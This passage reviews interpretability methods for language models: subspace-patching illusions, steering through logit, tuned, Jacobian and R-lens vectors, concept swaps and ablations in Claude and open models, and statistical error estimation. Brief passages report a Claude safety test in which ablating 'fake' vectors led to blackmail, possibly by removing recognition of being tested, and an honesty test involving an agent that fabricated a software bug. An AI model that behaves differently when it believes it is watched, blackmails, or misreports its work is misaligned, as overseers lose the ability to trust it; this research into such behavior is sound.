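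The gap can be much larger inside the network. In a movie review processed by Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole state at one verb produced 9% of the effect of changing the entire input. Intervening along the DAS direction produced 86%. This fell to 9% when the researchers froze the later attention patterns, so the intervention had worked mainly by changing where later heads attended.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect next to the whole-state effect at the same place. If the whole state has no significant effect there, a learned effect is not evidence that the model uses that place. They also recommend measuring the effect of the whole state together with one other region of the text, since a copy at one position can fail because the other positions still hold the original information.

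### The subspace-patching illusion

In an extreme case, a learned direction has an effect where the whole state has none. Makelov and colleagues (2024) call this an interpretability illusion. Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state records the planet, with 0 for Mars and 1 for Earth, but no later layer reads it. The second coordinate controls how strongly the model prefers "blue" to "red", but it is 0 for both planets. The two hidden states are then

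$$h_{\text{Mars}} = (0, 0), \qquad h_{\text{Earth}} = (1, 0).$$

Copying the whole Earth state into the Mars run has no effect, because the second coordinate stays at 0. Copying only the part along $d = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ does have an effect. The difference between the states has a component of $1/\sqrt{2}$ along $d$, so the new state is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the preference for "blue" rises by 0.5. The direction appears to hold the planet and control the color only because it combines a disconnected coordinate, which varies but has no effect, with a dormant one, which has an effect but doesn't vary.

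Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task that involved identifying which of two people received an object. Patching one direction in a feed-forward network reduced the difference between the two names' logits by 46.7%, while patching the network's whole output increased it by 8%.

Wu and colleagues (2024) dispute this interpretation, arguing that such effects can still be meaningful. One reason to take this seriously is that whether a coordinate is dormant depends on the prompts. If the second coordinate varied on questions about other planets, the model might use it in normal operation, and a test limited to Mars and Earth would miss this. The disagreement is partly about the experiment's purpose, since an illusory direction can be used to control the model without showing how it answered the original prompt.

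Comparing effect sizes won't catch every illusion. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that in one of Makelov and colleagues' toy models, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state. An effect larger than the whole state's is a reason to look more closely at a direction, but is not enough to reject it. On the task with two names, Makelov and colleagues judged one residual-stream direction to be faithful, although it reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole state.

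### Choose an outcome that a push cannot easily satisfy

The most direct measure of a swap is how often the predicted answer becomes the top one. It also helps to record the change in log odds between the predicted and original answers, and the change in the logit of the swapped-in word itself. A large rise for "Earth" and a small one for "blue" would suggest that the swap acted directly on the output logits, even if the top answer stayed "red".

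KL divergence is less suitable as the only measure because any disturbance increases it. In Noël's data, alignment with the output tokens also correlated more strongly with KL divergence (0.295) than with whether the top token changed (0.100). The top token changed in only 1.7–11.0% of cases, though, so lower statistical power may explain some of the gap. Averages can also mislead when effects go in both directions. In 46% of Noël's measurements, the ablation made the original top token more likely.

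Nanda considers interventions less reliable when researchers score them on sampled text. In one Claude experiment, ablating lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional" led to misbehavior in a safety test. The ablation may have removed the model's unstated recognition that it was being tested. It may also have only stopped the model from writing that the situation looked fake, which would have affected the text that followed. Nanda still expects some real effect, because the unmodified model avoided blackmail even when it didn't mention the test.

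A good control is to block the same words in the output without changing the hidden states. If that changes the behavior just as much, the ablation provides little evidence about hidden reasoning. Scoring the next token after a fixed text, where possible, avoids the problem altogether.

### Estimate the error from questions, not samples

A test with 30 questions and eight sampled answers to each yields 240 answers, but it may be only as precise as a test with 30. If $n$ is the number of questions, $m$ the number of samples per question, $p$ the accuracy and $r$ the correlation between samples of the same question, the standard error is

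$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\cdot\frac{1 + (m-1)\,r}{m}}.$$

With 30 questions and eight samples per question, the standard error at 50% accuracy is 3.2 percentage points if the samples are independent and 6.8 if their correlation is 0.5. If all eight samples of a question always agree, the extra seven add no information, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/30}$, or about 9 points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 32% to 68%. In that case, taking 80 samples per question wouldn't narrow the interval, and reducing the standard error to 3 points would take about 280 questions.

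Comparing two lenses on the same questions helps because some questions are hard for both, but 30 questions is still a small sample. Suppose the lenses differ on six questions and one lens wins five of them. That lens leads by 13 percentage points, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time if the lenses were equally good.

A bootstrap handles this by repeatedly drawing whole questions at random, each with all its samples, and recalculating the score. Questions that share a source should also stay together. For example, Tanyel and Ayvaz always resample a pair of prompts along with its reversed version.

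The interval should also account for any choices made using the same data. Earlier researchers reported that a learned sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4B scored 109.8% at a site where copying the whole state scores exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the experiment and got 114.7%, with an interval of 85.0% to 137.4% after accounting for the choice of the best layer. Without that correction, readers could easily mistake noise for evidence that the direction outperforms the whole state.

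## What interventions show when the projections are compared

Before the Jacobian lens existed, *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compared the logit lens, the tuned lens, SAEs and linear probes as tools for changing the behavior of GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. These models are small by current standards, so the ranking is mostly of historical interest. But the choice of outcome favored the lenses, and the same problem affects newer comparisons.

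### The 2024 comparison

A lens turns a hidden state into token scores, so editing through a lens requires a way back. Bhalla and colleagues raised one token's score and mapped the edited scores back into the residual stream with the pseudoinverse of $W_U$. In the simplest case, raising the score of token $i$ by $\beta$ moves the hidden state by

$$\beta\,W_U^{\dagger} e_i = \beta\,(W_U^{\top} W_U)^{-1} u_i,$$

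where $u_i$ is the token's row of $W_U$ and $e_i$ is a vector with a 1 for that token and 0 elsewhere. Of all possible moves, this one comes closest to raising the chosen token's score and leaving the rest alone. For probes, and for steering vectors as a baseline, they simply added a multiple of the direction.

The experiments used ten topics, including coffee, chess and San Francisco, and 210 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a favorite dad joke. An intervention succeeded if the topic's name appeared in the next 30 tokens. Measuring the length of each edit relative to the hidden state allowed methods to be compared at equal strength. Llama 3.1 8B graded the coherence of the text, and its grades correlated with human ratings at 0.71 to 0.94, depending on the model that wrote the text.

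The logit lens and the tuned lens generally had the highest success rates for a given length of edit. They succeeded around 50% and 60% of the time, respectively, while the text stayed about as coherent as unedited text. Only a supervised dictionary trained with steering in mind did comparably well, and it was available for just one model. SAEs, probes and steering vectors needed much larger edits. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the SAEs' results to mislabeled features. For example, a feature labeled as references to coffee sometimes encoded beans. The probes classified every test sentence correctly but had probably learned coincidences in the training sentences.

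Also, even small lens edits sharply reduced the text's coherence, and at high strength the models just repeated "yoga". Asking the models to talk about the topic gave a better balance of success and coherence than any of the interpretability methods.

This outcome favors lenses because success only requires the model to write "coffee", and both lenses start from the vector that raises the logit of "coffee". The hidden state for a dad-joke prompt may have had nothing to do with coffee, so the test measures control over the output and gives little evidence of whether a readout is faithful. Bhalla and colleagues had no logit-lens edit to try when they wanted the models to write in French, because no single token represents writing in French. Even when the SAE and lens edits for the same topic both worked, they were nearly perpendicular, so success along one direction doesn't show that the model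 uses that direction.

### Ablating and swapping the same concept

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a harder test, because it uses concepts the model has to work out for itself, such as Mars on the planet prompt. For each of the three main lenses, the researchers removed the hidden state's component along the lens's vector for the concept and measured the KL divergence in the output. On two-hop factual questions, ablating the Jacobian lens's vector caused roughly twice as much divergence as ablating the logit lens's or the tuned lens's vector.

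A difference in length between the removed components could explain the factor of two. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so removing a component 41% longer would double the divergence even if both components lay along the same direction. The study doesn't report matching the lengths. It also describes the ablation as acting at the readout position in one place and at all positions in another, so a replication should try both.

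The researchers then swapped one intermediate for another. At all three model sizes tested, swaps along the Jacobian lens's vectors produced the answer implied by the replacement substantially more often than swaps along the other lenses' vectors. In the main test of 50 two-hop prompts, the Jacobian lens's swaps succeeded on 54% of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The swaps are better evidence than the ablations, because a larger disturbance alone would seldom produce that specific answer.

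To compute (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, a model can go through 21 and 42 on the way to 49. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 made the top answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The answer depended on which step was replaced, so the vector for 63 can't have worked just by raising the probability of its own token.

Swapping the lens vectors that correspond to 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, so the first addition seems to use some other representation. The study's earlier swaps of number words had also failed, and like 4 and 17, those numbers were in the prompt. Perhaps Claude represents numbers it computes in a format close to the lens vectors and numbers it reads in another format.

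The researchers also patched the intermediate values without a lens. For Opus 4.5, they averaged hidden states over prompts where an intermediate had a different value and added the difference at one layer at a time. Replacing 21 changed the answer around layer 71, and replacing 42 changed it around layer 79. Replacing the final value worked only in the last few layers. The Jacobian lens shows each number at these same depths, so it seems to track when the model uses that number. But the logit lens also works fairly well that late in the network, so this doesn't show that the Jacobian lens is better.

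### R-lens ablations on open models

The R-lens's developers ran a smaller comparison on open models, using 30 two-hop questions. At the second-to-last position of each prompt, they removed the vector that the R-lens, the Jacobian lens or the logit lens assigned to the intermediate answer. In one version they removed it from only the first half of the layers, and in another from all of them. They sampled eight answers per question before and after the removal, had a small GPT-5.4 model grade them, and measured the relative loss of accuracy.

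In nearly every model, ablating the R-lens vectors reduced accuracy much more than ablating either of the others, especially in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The exceptions were the two smaller mixture-of-experts models, where ablating the R-lens vectors in only the first half of the layers did not have this larger effect.

These results suggest that the R-lens's clearer early readouts come from directions the model relies on. But 30 questions is a small sample no matter how many answers are drawn for each, and any change that damages the model enough would also lower accuracy. Swaps along R-lens vectors would be a better test. Stronger amplification by the next feed-forward network probably doesn't explain the R-lens's larger effects, at least in Qwen3.6-27B, where that network amplified R-lens and Jacobian lens vectors to a similar degree.

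### Splitting a concept's vector in two

A lens vector can have a larger effect than the vectors it is compared with and still capture only a small part of how the model represents a concept. To measure how much it captures, the Claude researchers first built a vector for each concept without using a lens. They recorded the hidden state just before Claude answered a request to "Tell me about" the concept, then subtracted the average hidden state for 100 other concepts.

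The researchers approximated this vector by a sum of 16 lens vectors with positive weights. This sum is the token-linked part, which held a median of 6–7% of the variance, and the rest of the vector is the remainder. Claude then had to think of an item from one of fourteen categories, such as sports, and name it. At every position, the researchers replaced its choice with a random item from the same category that wasn't among Claude's ten most likely outputs. They gave every change the same length and counted a success if the new item reached the top five.

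A second experiment used 90 two-hop questions. The researchers averaged hidden states over prompts that implied the same intermediate in different ways, and split each average using 25 lens vectors. The token-linked part typically held about 10–15% of the variance. Here a success required the implied answer to come first. The results were:

| What the swap exchanged | Naming the item (top five) | Two-hop question (top answer) |
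|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors alone | 88% | 60% |
| Token-linked part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The naming experiment used the same length for both parts, so it shows that the token-linked part has a much larger effect per unit of length. In the original vector, the token-linked part has 6.5% of the variance and therefore about a quarter of the full vector's length, since $\sqrt{0.065} \approx 0.25$, while the remainder has about 97%. Equalizing them makes the token-linked part nearly four times as long relative to the remainder as it was originally. Repeating the swaps at the original lengths would show how much each part contributes to the concept as the model represents it.

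The two columns also suggest that the naming test makes the lens look better than it is. Lens vectors did much better than the token-linked part when Claude had to name the new item itself, but no better when the answer was something that followed from it. The remainder's success rate rose from 5% on the naming test to 28% on the second test, even though the second test required the answer to rank first rather than in the top five. Some of the lens vectors' success at naming therefore probably comes from raising the logit of the word being named. The size of this effect is unclear because the two experiments differ in other ways, including how the researchers built the vectors.

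A third experiment intervened on the user's message rather than on Claude's answer. The researchers told Claude that they might have implanted a thought and asked what it was. They added a vector for a concept such as "lightning" at every token of the message, then started Claude's reply with a claim to have detected a thought. With lens vectors, Claude named the right concept on most trials. It didn't say "lightning" earlier in the reply, so the vector wasn't simply promoting the word everywhere. The token-linked part worked nearly as often at its best strength, while the remainder produced few correct reports even at several times the strength.

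### What the clamping test can establish

The remainder might affect the answer indirectly, if later layers detect the concept in it and write the token-linked part back into the hidden state, where that part then produces the answer. To test this, the researchers used a control they call clamping: they swapped the remainder while holding the relevant lens coordinates at their values from an unmodified run, at every position and layer. The remainder's success at naming fell from 5% to zero, and its effect in the implanted-thought experiment fell nearly to zero.

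The zero for naming is close to guaranteed. In the last layers, a token's lens vector nearly matches its row of $W_U$, so the vector's dot product with the hidden state is the token's logit, apart from normalization. Clamping the coordinates there therefore holds the new item's logit near its original value, which was too low for the top ten. The item could then reach the top five only if several other candidates fell. The effect would vanish regardless of its route through the middle layers.

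The drop from 28% to 6% on two-hop questions is more informative, because the answer is a different word from the intermediate. But the clamp covered all the tokens in the token-linked part, and for China these could include "Beijing" or "Chinese", which answer some questions about China. A fairer test would leave possible answers out of the clamp and release it in the last few layers. Even then, clamping at the original values would keep the old concept in place, a problem raised in the previous section.

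### Tasks that work without the token-linked content

Most of these tests measure what the model says about a concept, which favors directions built from output tokens. The study found weaker effects on other kinds of behavior. In the Spanish-passage experiment, for example, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language Claude named but not the language it used to continue the passage.

This contrast is informative because "Spanish" appeared in the readouts at similar rates in both tasks. But the researchers made the swap only at the question's tokens, so later positions could still attend to the passage's hidden states, which contained Spanish. This access didn't help the model name the language, so the tasks do differ, but the difference could be in which positions each task reads from as well as in which directions it uses.

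In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) interpret the contrast through global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a small amount of information widely available for flexible tasks while routine processing continues separately. They note that the swap disrupts only Claude's explicit reports and flexible inferences. This fits the theory, but it would also fit a model that just uses the passage more directly for some tasks.

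The evidence on line length is harder to interpret. Claude continued eleven passages with regular line breaks and broke the lines in roughly the right place. When the researchers swapped the lens vectors for counts in the forties with those for counts in the sixties, the line breaks didn't move. When they asked Claude for the length of a line, the same kind of swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

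But number words were almost absent from the readouts while Claude was only continuing the text, so the swap had little of either lens vector to exchange and could hardly change anything. The unchanged line breaks therefore suggest that Claude tracks line length in a form that the number-word vectors don't capture, and they don't show that the model ignored a number it was representing.

The study reports only readouts for tense. When Claude predicted the next word of a passage set in the past, it chose a suitable word although "past" never appeared in the readouts. "Past" did appear when Claude was asked when the events took place. In another test, the output of a linear probe for tense, with the probe's token-linked part removed, rose by six standard deviations on sentences that were actually in the past tense, yet "past" still ranked low in the lens. Claude evidently represents tense in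 a form that the lens doesn't show, but without an intervention it is unclear whether this form determines the choice of verb.

The broadest test was the ablation of the ten strongest lens vectors at each position. Accuracy on two-hop questions fell nearly to zero when the ablation covered the widest range of layers. On ordinary text, by contrast, next-token predictions changed much less. Across fourteen tasks, the results for Sonnet 4.5 fell into two broad groups:

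| Little affected | Fell well below unmodified Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Trivia questions |
| Finding the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Extracting an answer from a passage | Summarizing |
| Classifying sentiment | Translating |
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable | Writing sonnets |

The ablation hurt performance on math problems much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. This suggests that written steps can replace some of the intermediate content that the ablation removes.

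The researchers call the tasks that survive "automatic" and count one-step factual recall among them. The poor result on trivia questions doesn't fit this well, since many need only a single fact. Another explanation is that the tasks on the left let the model choose from given options or copy from the text, while those on the right require it to produce its own words. Removing vectors for words would do more damage to the tasks on the right, even when the reasoning is simple. This explanation can't be complete either, because Claude continued most ordinary text well during the ablation, which also requires producing words. Giving the model the same trivia questions with and without answer options would help distinguish the two explanations.

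### Why the Jacobian lens comes out ahead

The Jacobian lens may have larger effects than the logit lens because it corrects for changes in coordinates between layers. In Claude, the cosine similarity between a token's Jacobian-lens and logit-lens vectors rises from near zero around layer 38 to about 0.7 around layer 58, then approaches 1 in the last layers. If this correction explains the difference in effects, the difference should be large at layer 38 and almost disappear in the last layers. Swaps of intermediates take effect at earlier layers than swaps of answers, often where the logit lens's vectors are still wrong.

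Readouts from a smaller model are consistent with this explanation. *J-Space* (2026) applied both lenses to the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, using a prompt about the animal that spins webs. The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, while "spider" appeared in the logit lens only after layer 26. Measuring each lens's swap success one layer at a time would test the explanation directly.

Including effects on later tokens may help the Jacobian lens, but the template lens is evidence that it isn't necessary. The template lens learns from passages that stop just before a given word, so it uses only the next word, and it involves no derivatives. For single-token intermediates, its swaps worked about as well as the Jacobian lens's, modestly better on one set of questions and worse on another.

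The template lens did much better than the Jacobian lens on longer words. Swapping its vector for Tchaikovsky with its vector for Beethoven changed Claude's answer about a composer's nationality from "Russian" to "German", while swapping the Jacobian lens vectors for the fragments "tch" and "beeth" did not. The template lens's success also suggests that learning from correlations doesn't fully explain the tuned lens's poor results. The tuned lens's training target may be the bigger problem, since training it to match the final output on ordinary text rewards skipping intermediate steps.

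The third explanation is that the lens matches what the tests measure. Let $v_w$ be the Jacobian lens vector for token $w$, and move the hidden state a small distance $\varepsilon$ along a unit vector $a$. With the final normalization's scale held fixed, the logit of $w$ changes on average by about

$$\varepsilon\,(a \cdot v_w) = \varepsilon\,\|v_w\|\cos(a, v_w).$$

For a step of a given length, no direction raises this average more than $v_w$. At layer 58, an equally long step along the logit-lens vector would raise it only about 70% as much. The Jacobian lens therefore has a built-in advantage on any test that scores how often the model names $w$. This probably accounts for part of the 88% success rate at naming, but it can't explain why replacing 21 with 63 gives 133.

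The study also reports an effect on honesty, a behavior that involves more than naming a single word. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when asked, then tested it without asking for them. In situations where an agent had fabricated a software bug, the model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Ablating the lens vectors for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22, while the untrained model stayed at 0.25.

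On a second test, a similar ablation raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but it also raised the untrained model's score from 0.38 to 0.48. Some of the effect on that test was therefore not specific to what training had added. In both tests, graders scored written text, and the model may need some of the ablated words to admit that it did something wrong. The study doesn't report the same ablations with logit-lens vectors, so these results can't show whether the Jacobian lens was needed.

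Better coordinates and the match to the outcome both have some support as explanations, and both could be true. Better coordinates are the more likely reason for the lead on two-hop questions, where the answer is a different word from the one swapped in. However, in Neel Nanda's independent replication, part of a commentary that the Claude researchers invited, swapping the intermediate and swapping the answer were about equally effective on some prompts in Qwen3.6-27B. On those prompts, the vector for the intermediate may have worked partly by promoting the answer directly.
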